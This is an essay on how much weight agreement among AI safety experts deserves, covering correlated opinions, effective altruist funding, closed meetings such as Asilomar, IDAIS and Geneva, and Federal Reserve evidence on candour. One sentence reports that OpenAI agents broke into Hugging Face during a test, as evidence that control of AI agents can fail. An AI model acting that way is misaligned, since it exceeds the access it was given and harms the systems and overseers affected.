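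Roman Yampolskiy, who founded a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville, endorsed the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that cryptographers plan for the worst case, so people in AI safety "should assume that AI will become maximally capable". Taken literally, that is itself a strong assumption about the upper limit of AI's capabilities.

The survey would have counted Weld and Yampolskiy as agreeing, which was accurate in that both accepted the sentence. But Weld, unlike Yampolskiy, did not consider superhuman AI an urgent problem, so the count could have misled anyone who inferred that both men did.

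Lin had reservations about a principle that calls for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". He told Conn that if one multiplies a tiny probability by the loss of everything, the large numbers "might break the math" and make a very remote danger look overwhelmingly important. He agreed with the principle in general, but thought a lot depended on what "commensurate" meant. Longtermists and their critics disagree about much the same thing, so the guests had agreed on the wording without settling the dispute.

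### How much a hundred opinions are worth

Even a fair vote of a whole field can mislead if its members got their opinions from the same sources. Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, and their errors are about equally large. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors. At r = 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict anyone else's, and at r = 1 they all make the same mistake.

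If a single estimate has variance s², the average of all n estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. Setting these equal shows how many independent opinions the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 opinions and r = 0.2, this gives 100/20.8, or about five. These numbers, like those in the voting example, are an illustration and not an estimate for Asilomar.

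| Average correlation r | 100 opinions are worth | 1,000 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.2 adding people can never raise the total above five. More signatures from the same milieu therefore add almost nothing. Five people who were independent of the hundred and of one another would carry about as much weight as the hundred together.

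The formula concerns shared errors, not agreement. A hundred surveyors may agree on a mountain's height because each measured it well, and their small remaining errors may be unrelated. Agreement among FLI's guests is therefore not enough to infer a high r. A critic has to show that the guests had influences in common.

### Evidence of shared influences

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to show this. It examines how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself, looking at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography. The 2024 study was not a survey, so it does not measure how strongly people's opinions were correlated.

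Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. One of these groups was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as a leading priority, and its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety.

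Shazeda Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that her team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The people they found had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some philosophy. Newcomers read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Members posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

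This is good evidence that r was above zero, though the team's starting point may exaggerate it, because people found through a single donor's grants will naturally have a donor in common. People who share a donor also don't always share beliefs. Ahmed recalls in Hendrix (2024, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that some professors used Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Other people wore the movement's merchandise and told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

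The study also describes the community as it was from 2022, five years after Asilomar. FLI's guests in 2017 included the heads of Google and of the American Civil Liberties Union, who presumably formed their opinions somewhere other than a web forum. The findings apply better to the institutes in Oxford and Berkeley than to the whole guest list.

Ahmed and her co-authors published in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. One of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that much work of this kind had been hard to publish. The other, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative about the people they described. The editors may well be right that computer science journals discourage such criticism. But reviewers who share a complaint are likely to miss some of its weaknesses, just as AI safety researchers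 may miss the weaknesses in one another's forum posts.

Funding can influence many people in the same way, even where nobody intends it. *Epistemics Part 1* argues that effective altruists' spending makes some positions look more authoritative than they are. Its examples include research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium, and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI. A prize can also reward a good argument against the donor's view, so its effect depends largely on who judges the entries.

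### Criticism from inside the field

Some of the sharpest critics worked at the institutes in question. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that the existing ways of studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might increase the danger.

In a later version, Cremer and Kemp object to the "techno-utopian approach", which they say dominates the field. Its followers define an existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, not just human extinction. That definition seems natural only to people who accept several ethical views that most people do not hold, including longtermism and utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible. Anyone who accepts them all will probably accept the field's priorities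 too, so part of the agreement among its members comes from the definition they started with.

Cremer and Kemp have said that they agree with parts of each of these views. Their argument also has a limit, because people don't need to be utilitarians or longtermists to object to a machine that kills everyone alive. The definition matters more when people compare that danger with others, such as climate change, or decide what is worth sacrificing to avoid it.

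*An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood* reviews the field's estimates of how likely various catastrophes are. It concludes that people in the field still often cite figures based on poor uses of a method when better ones exist. One would expect this sort of error in a group whose members trust one another too readily, though people in many other fields also repeat bad statistics.

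A person can believe that AI is dangerous without trusting the consensus of effective altruists. *Against EA community received wisdom* argued against relying on that consensus to answer practical questions about society, although its author, a doctoral student in AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the probability that AI kills everyone above 10%.

In early 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted an anonymous critique of more than 20,000 words. They wrote that when the movement's organisations looked for "value-aligned" people, they meant people who accepted a whole package of beliefs, including longtermism. They also wrote that a few funders were so powerful that anyone with a fundamental objection would be wise to keep quiet. As an example, they alleged that senior figures had tried to stop Cremer and Kemp from publishing their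 paper, largely for fear of offending donors. An anonymous account of a private dispute is weak evidence, and the paper did come out. If people did keep quiet for this reason, though, outsiders saw more agreement than there was.

The ten said each had reached most of their criticisms independently, before they compared notes. That may be true, but they belonged to the same movement and had watched the same scandals, so their agreement should count for less as evidence, just as everyone else's should. One reader who disagreed replied that they wanted only some kinds of diversity. They had asked for more people from the Global South and more critics of capitalism, but not for more conservatives.

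### The leaders' meetings

The anonymous critics wanted more openness about the movement's closed meetings. According to EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism has held a yearly gathering since 2016 for "a few dozen core members", including major donors and the founders of organisations. It was first called the Leaders' Forum. In 2020 the organisers renamed it the Coordination Forum to emphasise coordination and decision-making over leadership, and later added "Meta".

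Another critic complained that little information came out about these meetings or any decisions made at them. A staff member who had helped run them replied that guests mostly exchanged news, identified problems and asked for advice. As far as the staff knew, nobody had used the event to make broad decisions about the movement. The critic doubted that organisations would send people to a meeting that had no effect on what they did afterwards.

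Both could be right, because the founders and donors could go home without having voted on anything but with more similar opinions than they had brought, which would raise r. If they then made separate decisions, these would look like independent judgements, and outsiders could not easily tell that they had a common origin.

The organisers became more open after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, in November 2022. In *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, they acknowledged that the crisis had eroded trust and promised to publish a summary of the guests' answers to a survey. When they later published results, they warned that the answers represented the average opinion of the people who had accepted the invitation, not the views of effective altruism. They added that the group made no collective decisions and that its members disagreed about a lot. FLI had been less cautious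 in 2017, when it wanted to discern "the AI community's shared vision" from a survey of its guests.

### What defenders can answer

Defenders can reply that every new field starts small. In 2015 few people studied the long-term risks of AI, so an organiser who wanted informed guests had to invite many of them. They were bound to have read the same books, because there were so few on the subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, researchers avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

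This is a good defence of the organisers' conduct, but it does not make the agreement stronger evidence, because opinions with a common origin are correlated even when that origin is innocent. A field's small size is a reason to state its conclusions more tentatively until people with other backgrounds have examined them.

A better reply is that the guests were less alike than the critics suppose. Weld and Yampolskiy disagreed about how much superhuman AI mattered and, apparently, about how soon it might come. The speakers at Asilomar included Yann LeCun, who later became a prominent sceptic of extinction risk, and Yoshua Bengio, who became one of the best-known people warning of it. Lin, who thought the field had no cohesive identity, praised the mix of guests to Conn, mentioning economists, ethicists and an actor.

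These differences suggest that r was well below 1, though as the table shows, even a modest correlation substantially weakens agreement as evidence. They also make it harder to use the principles as evidence of shared concern, since people who disagree so much may share little more than the wording. So the more defenders stress the variety of the guests, the less significance they can claim for the guests' agreement, and vice versa.

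The last answer is that concern has spread far beyond the people FLI invited. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and more than 100,000 people have signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. If outsiders examined the arguments and reached the same conclusion, the original circle's lack of independence would matter much less.

### How independent the later agreement is

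Some of the agreement is not independent at all, such as the California legislature's endorsement of FLI's finished list. Nobody counts the people who read a statement and decided not to sign it, so a total of 100,000 signatures shows that many people agree, but not what proportion of those who considered the matter.

Policy-makers can be persuaded without checking whether the experts reached their views independently. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists access to senior decision-makers, credibility, and early influence over the terms of the debate among the factors that help a network of experts persuade them. A closed meeting of eminent people can provide all three even if its conclusions are wrong.

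The original circle has also helped to pay for the spread of its ideas. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist charities spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says philanthropists fund fellowships for journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety. A senator who hears about extinction from an adviser and then reads about it in a magazine may think two independent sources agree, when both trace to the same donors. The arguments might still be sound, and the senator could check them, but the second source should add little to the senator's confidence.

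The field has since become less dependent on a single funder. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere turned a "one-donor field" into an international one. Researchers on a public salary have less reason to fear a private funder. But governments recruited some of their experts from the existing field, including Paul Christiano, who advises the American government's AI testing centre, so the field's intellectual influences have probably changed more slowly than its funding.

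The basic worry is much older than the circle. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, in which he warned that as machines became more capable, "the catastrophe" of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer". Wiener wrote this 55 years before the Puerto Rico conference, so no donor of the 2010s can have influenced him. But the later researchers could have read Wiener, so their agreement with him is not fully independent evidence.

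Events provide a more independent reason for concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Someone who had never heard of Asilomar could learn from this that AI agents sometimes do serious things their developers did not want. The break-in supports the claim that control can fail, but it is much weaker evidence for a risk of extinction. To assess that risk, people still have to rely largely on argument and expert judgement.

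Agreement from critics is also stronger evidence than agreement from allies. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that concentrates on present and near-future harms, finds gaps and weaknesses in both longtermism and effective altruism, but its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that the long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously. However, AlgorithmWatch rejects an exclusive focus on human-level AI and thinks superintelligence gets too much attention. People with few ties to the original circle therefore agree that the danger merits study, but there is much less independent support for making it the top priority.

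## The case for small, private meetings

A private meeting may be the best place for members of a small circle to talk, even if their agreement is weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute said in 2015 that the restrictions at its Puerto Rico conference were meant "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions".

The fullest defence comes from *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of meetings between AI experts from China, the United States and other countries. The guide recommends confidentiality about who said what, because it would "make it easier for participants to speak freely". Guest, Aird and Heide drew on the history of similar meetings, handbooks of unofficial diplomacy and their own judgement, and acknowledged that they had limited experience of such dialogues.

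The candour argument is the claim that people disclose doubts, concessions and sensitive facts only when nobody can quote them. As a defence of closed meetings it needs five premises:

1. People withhold some of their views when others can attribute those views to them.
2. The withheld views matter for safety.
3. Small private meetings draw them out.
4. No more open format would do as well.
5. The gain outweighs the loss of legitimacy.

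The first, third and fourth are empirical. The second is mostly empirical too, though people who disagree about which risks are serious will also disagree about which secrets matter. The fifth is a value judgement, because data on candour can't settle how much accountability to give up for it.

Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways". They think it is still worthwhile when unofficial experts meet, but suspect that it may do more harm than good at meetings between governments. Their defence therefore does not cover the closed round tables at Bletchley Park.

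### Employees and their employers

An engineer who thinks her company is rushing its tests could lose her job for telling a reporter. But she might privately tell researchers elsewhere, who could then look for the same problem in their own models.

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, employees of leading AI developers often say at off-the-record meetings that their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation on safety for fear of antitrust law. But the companies had been hinting at the same problem in public for years, so these employees were hardly contradicting their employers' public position.

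Employees also say more in public than the first premise suggests. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research. A hundred of them added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, called for "unprecedented measures", although his chief executive reportedly opposed an AI regulator that same year.

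But most signatories took little risk. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and the statement criticises no company. A signatory might still keep quiet about a failed test at her own laboratory. Employees probably withhold specific facts about their employers more than general fears about AI.

A private conference probably would not draw those facts out. At Puerto Rico, a DeepMind employee with a complaint would have spoken in front of DeepMind's three founders and Google's general counsel. A promise not to quote her would have kept her out of the newspapers, but her employer would still have heard the complaint.

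### Competitors discussing restraint

A company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do the same. To find out whether they would, executives have to tell one another what would make them stop, and none of them wants to be the first to announce that.

American antitrust law makes such conversations risky. According to Lawfare, if a court considered a coordinated pause to be an agreement to limit output, it would find the pause illegal per se, meaning without weighing the benefits. The risk depends on how firmly the scheme commits the companies to pausing.

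The Frontier Model Forum shows how much antitrust concerns can inhibit a private group. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. More privacy would not have helped, because these competitors already had a private place to talk.

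Talking in public can carry legal risk. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from statements by the companies' own executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

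Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over an alleged agreement that may have harmed the companies' subscribers. A defender of closed meetings could say that executives who discuss restraint openly can get sued for it. But if the companies did make an illegal agreement, secrecy would only have hidden it from those subscribers. And a conference's confidentiality rule does not stop a court from ordering people to testify.

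Legal permission would help more. A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about listed security risks or coordinate a delay to address them. A company would have to prove it acted in good faith and solely for that purpose, and notify the Department of Justice before joining a coordinated delay. Just Security's contributors support the bill and gave its sponsors comments on it, so they are not neutral. But its safeguards show that talks can be private without being hidden from the government.

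The companies have also sought a much broader exemption. Trump's administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Others doubt that any exemption is necessary. One position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors is that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

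### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The argument for privacy seems stronger when participants come from rival countries. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from such countries, separate from government negotiations. The best-documented series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on the eve of the Bletchley Park summit. The Safe AI Forum runs the series. Its executive director, Fynn Heide, is one of the three writers of the organisers' guide. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and then became an independent non-profit. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000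 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, was a partner for the Venice meeting, and two Shanghai research institutes were partners for the Shanghai meeting.

International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reproduces four statements with their signatories. The table summarises the statements. In 2025 the organisers were planning a fifth meeting for early 2026.

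| Meeting | Listed signatories | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Treating AI safety as a "global public good", with emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification |
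| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that other countries can verify, and systems that are safe by design |

Most signatories are professors or heads of institutes. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the four statements. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody listed an affiliation with OpenAI or Google DeepMind on any of the statements.

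The meetings gave these scientists access to senior Chinese officials and company executives, to whom they presented their statements in Beijing and Shanghai. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements when writing policy. He helped to found the series, so his account is not independent. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that three signatories, Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, are among the leaders of the AI safety institute that China founded in June 2025. They were already eminent and might have had those posts anyway, but the organisers were clearly inviting people with influence.

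It is harder to find an effect on the companies. The Venice statement, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called for developers to demonstrate that their systems do not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing, one of which concerned cyberattacks. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had built models with advanced hacking abilities. Guest and colleagues had warned organisers about this sort of disappointment. They advised organisers to make sure participants understood how little influence some of the others had in their home institutions, because trust suffers when an institution acts against what its own people said.

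The statements also aren't evidence that privacy made anybody more candid. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who joined from the second statement on, were warning of extreme risks in public anyway. Privacy may matter more to the Chinese participants, but Guest and colleagues think that closer ties to their government may limit what they can say even inside the meeting. They also consider it neither possible nor desirable to hide the guest list from governments, so privacy does little for a participant who fears his own government more than the press.

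Their best example of what privacy can achieve comes from a handbook of unofficial diplomacy. Two groups of participants each believed that their own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The facilitator, Jones, broke the deadlock by pointing this out. The groups probably would not have described their own governments' disarray in front of reporters.

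### The talks in Geneva

In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed a more secretive set of talks. Firstpost (2024), citing that report, says staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, which mediates in conflict regions, led the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. DailyAI adds that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent.

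These talks included companies that could act on what they heard, but no Chinese developer, so nobody could offer to match an American company's restraint. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the participants said the talks let both sides discuss the risks and encourage investment in safety research. The meetings were secret, so outsiders have little other evidence to judge them by.

A defender could contrast the unofficial expert talks in Geneva with the first official US-Chinese dialogue on AI, held there in 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged to have "failed to deliver meaningful progress". But the officials had the harder task, because whatever they said committed their governments, while the experts only had to talk. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began another dialogue in September 2026. Crediting the unofficial talks with any of this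 would require testimony from the officials who arranged it.

### The Pugwash precedent

The usual precedent for such talks is Pugwash, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. There were 22 participants, including seven Americans and three from the Soviet Union, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *British Pugwash Group*. Everyone attended as an individual. According to Scientific Russia, the organisers invited no media, and participants waited until the end to tell journalists which issues they had discussed. The movement described its meetings as "private, but not secret", according to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009).

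Pugwash offers good support for the third premise. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences* recounts that members of the official negotiating teams attended Pugwash workshops on nuclear forces from January 1980. They exchanged views off the record with military and civilian analysts and looked for ways around obstacles in the negotiations. Negotiators who suggest a concession in public have already partly made it, so they have an obvious reason to try it out in private. British Pugwash (2025) also describes the meetings as a channel to "the highest levels of government". Both accounts come from branches of the movement, which has an interest in appearing important. The Nobel committee was independent, but the peace prize it awarded Pugwash in 1995 was for its "efforts" and does not show which treaties would have failed without them.

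The history also suggests that privacy can reduce a group's credibility. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. Even though Pugwash kept reporters out, many Americans distrusted it because Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist they considered sympathetic to communism, paid for much of it. President Johnson's administration avoided dealing with it for fear of political attacks.

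Governments owned nuclear weapons, so a physicist who could reach his government could reach the people who controlled them. But private companies own most advanced AI systems, so a professor who persuades a minister still has to hope that the minister can persuade the companies.

### Information that should stay secret

Some information is dangerous to publish, even when the speaker is willing to share it. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in encryption used to secure internet communications, according to *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both companies were working with the US government on a response. Publishing the details before anyone could fix the weaknesses would have helped attackers. Distillation is a milder case. Companies trying to detect it may want to share suspicious accounts and patterns of behaviour with each other,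 but publishing that information would show the culprits what to change.

This is the hardest part of the case for privacy to dispute, but it justifies something much narrower than a typical conference. The Chatham House Rule is unsuitable here because it protects the speaker's identity but leaves everyone free to use the information. FLI's stricter 2015 rule would have been a better choice.

Guest and colleagues go further and advise organisers of international dialogues to keep technical specifics out altogether. They argue that if participants take home ideas for building more powerful systems, laboratories may stop sending people, progress may accelerate before safety measures are ready, and more groups may acquire the know-how, which makes recklessness and misuse more likely. So usually only the few people who can do something about a dangerous capability should discuss it in detail.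 They can still tell the public that it exists, as the two companies did.

### What small size adds

Some advantages attributed to privacy come from having few people in the room. The table illustrates three of them using the approximate sizes of earlier meetings. The last column shows how quickly unanimity becomes unlikely as meetings grow, assuming that each person independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence. The 2% figure is invented.

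| Participants | Speaking time each in two hours | Pairs who could get to know each other | Chance that nobody objects to a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (Pugwash, 1957) | 5 minutes 27 seconds | 231 | 64% |
| 80 (Puerto Rico, 2015) | 1 minute 30 seconds | 3,160 | 20% |
| 150 (Asilomar, 2017) | 48 seconds | 11,175 | 5% |

Somebody with 48 seconds to speak can state a position but can't explain it, hear an objection and reconsider. Trust takes even longer to build, and Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals and excursions, and inviting some of the same people to successive meetings. When a large group is stuck on a text, they suggest handing the problem to a working group. In an example they take from Jones, Indian and Pakistani submariners might find a solution where the full delegations could not, because the submariners have worked in the same conditions.

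None of this requires secrecy. An organiser could broadcast a discussion among twenty people, although some of them might then perform for the audience. Private meetings can also be large. Pugwash, for example, went on to hold private conferences for 150 to 250 people. An organiser who needs small groups for drafting can form them within a larger meeting, as FLI did at Asilomar.

The choice of guests also matters more at a small meeting. One more sceptic among twenty people has a real chance of changing the discussion, so leaving that person out does more damage than it would at a conference of 150.

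### From private talk to a public statement

A critic can accept these reasons for talking in private and still object to the public statements that often follow in the name of a whole field or of humanity. FLI presented its 2017 principles as the shared vision of "the AI community". The scientists in Beijing wrote that "humanity again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe". Nobody had elected the scientists to speak for humanity, and their need to talk candidly among themselves does not give them that authority.

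One argument for publishing a statement rather than staying silent is that it lets outsiders see at least part of what participants are recommending. Guest and colleagues expect participants to have most of their influence through private conversations with their own institutions, which would take place even if the participants published nothing.

Guest and colleagues also give a positive reason to publish. American and Chinese developers might each neglect a safety measure because they expect the other side to neglect it. A joint statement shows both sides that experts in the other country are worried, and each side knows that the other has read it. This effect depends on who signs. An American official can learn from Fu Ying's signature that there is concern in China, which a general appeal on behalf of humanity would not show.

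These answers justify a statement by named people who speak for themselves, but not a claim to represent anyone else. The IDAIS statements do fairly well by that standard because they list their signatories. However, the organisers' headline for the Venice meeting attributed its message to "Western and Chinese scientists", although there were only 31 signatories, six of whom worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), which followed a meeting of experts in May 2026, also names participants and their employers, including Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute, so readers who look beyond the title can see whose consensus it was.

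If people hold back when others can quote them, as the candour argument assumes, they will also hold back in a statement they sign. The statement is then most likely to leave out the doubts and concessions that justified meeting in private. It is good evidence of what its signatories will defend in public but a poor guide to what they told one another, and a risk or policy it omits may have been the one they argued about most.

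## Does privacy make discussion more candid? Evidence from other committees

The candour argument assumes that people withhold some of their views when others can quote them. To test this at an AI safety meeting, a researcher would need records of both what guests said in private and what they said when they expected publication. Hosts who promise confidentiality have good reason not to keep a record of the private discussion. FLI, for example, published nothing from the breakout sessions at Asilomar. Better evidence comes from other bodies, above all the committee that sets American interest rates. Its staff kept transcripts of its private debates for years without most members knowing.

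### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) consists of the seven governors of the US Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. All of them speak at its meetings, though only twelve can vote at any one time. In the early 1990s the chairman, Alan Greenspan, would propose an interest rate, the others would respond, and the committee would vote.

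Fed staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then wiped. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from a congressman angry about its secrecy, most members learned that staff had typed up and kept transcripts before wiping the tapes. Greenspan argued against publishing them, saying that the record of future meetings would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

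This is about as close to an experiment as we can get with a real committee. Until the autumn of 1993, members thought outsiders would never read their remarks. Afterwards, they assumed that anyone could read them after five years. The members had not asked for the change, and researchers can now read what they said before and after it.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each participant spoke for or against Greenspan's proposal. After 1993 participants were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Meade and Stasavage also checked the votes, which the release of transcripts should not have affected because the Fed had always published them, and found no change. But members became less likely to argue against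 a proposal and then vote for it.

Members had often disagreed with Greenspan in discussion and then voted with him. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted over the same years. By her corrected figures, 19.3% of non-voters and 11.8% of voters spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. She had first reported 34% and 28%, before two other economists alerted her to an error. Meade suggests that some members may have set aside small disagreements when voting to protect the institution, or spoken up mainly to influence later meetings. She wrote that the correction left her 2005 conclusions intact, but it did not address the 2008 study, so that study's result is a little less certain.

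She also cites a much larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices dissented at a rate of 40% in their private conferences and 9% in their official decisions. But public voting doesn't always suppress disagreement. At the Bank of England, where members answer individually to Parliament, official dissent averaged 17% in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the rate at the US Federal Reserve.

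### Fewer questions and better preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) made the most detailed study of the 1993 change, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They expected publication to have two opposite effects. Members would prepare more carefully, because outsiders might notice their ignorance, but they would also conform more, because nobody wants to be the only one on record as wrong.

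Both effects should be strongest among newcomers, who still have a reputation to make. A simplified version of the standard economic model shows why. Observers who are judging a member give the latest performance a weight of

w = e / (h + e)

where h is the precision of what they already know about the member and e is the precision with which they can see the performance. Suppose publication doubles e from 1 to 2. For a newcomer with h = 1, the weight rises from 50% to 67%. For a veteran with h = 10, it rises only from 9% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a newcomer has more to gain from a good speech and more to lose from a foolish one.

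Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 people who were on the committee at the time of the change, covering the four years before it and the four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a program that sorts speech into topics by which words tend to occur together. From the topics a member discussed, they estimated how likely that member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan.

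They treated two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views they had prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, they had to respond to Greenspan and to one another, with less chance to prepare.

Comparing the years before and after 1993 can mislead because the economy changed and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. So the researchers also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, since anything that affected everyone equally would cancel out. In the table, the last two columns give the extra change for a member with twenty fewer years of experience at the Fed. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

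| Measure | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers against veterans, economic discussion | Newcomers against veterans, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Unclear | +30% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Statements | Unclear | −16% | Unclear | −34% |
| Questions | Unclear | −29% | Unclear | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | Unclear | Not measured | +3.5% |

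After 1993, members asked fewer questions and made fewer but longer speeches with more figures in them. Newcomers changed the most. In the economic discussion, they raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, which suggests they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they kept to a narrower range and talked less with their colleagues. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences, so newcomers were probably not already changing in these ways before 1993.

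The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on style. The committee as a whole showed no clear change in estimated dissent, and the 3.5% effect among newcomers lost its statistical significance when the researchers sorted the speech into 70 topics instead of 40. When they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, the effect was in the same direction but not significant. Publication clearly made the policy debate stiffer. It probably also made some members more deferential, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

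Hansen and colleagues then asked whether the preparation or the conformity mattered more. They counted a member as influential if other members later discussed the topics that member had raised. After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that better preparation had at least made up for the conformity, but not that monetary policy had improved.

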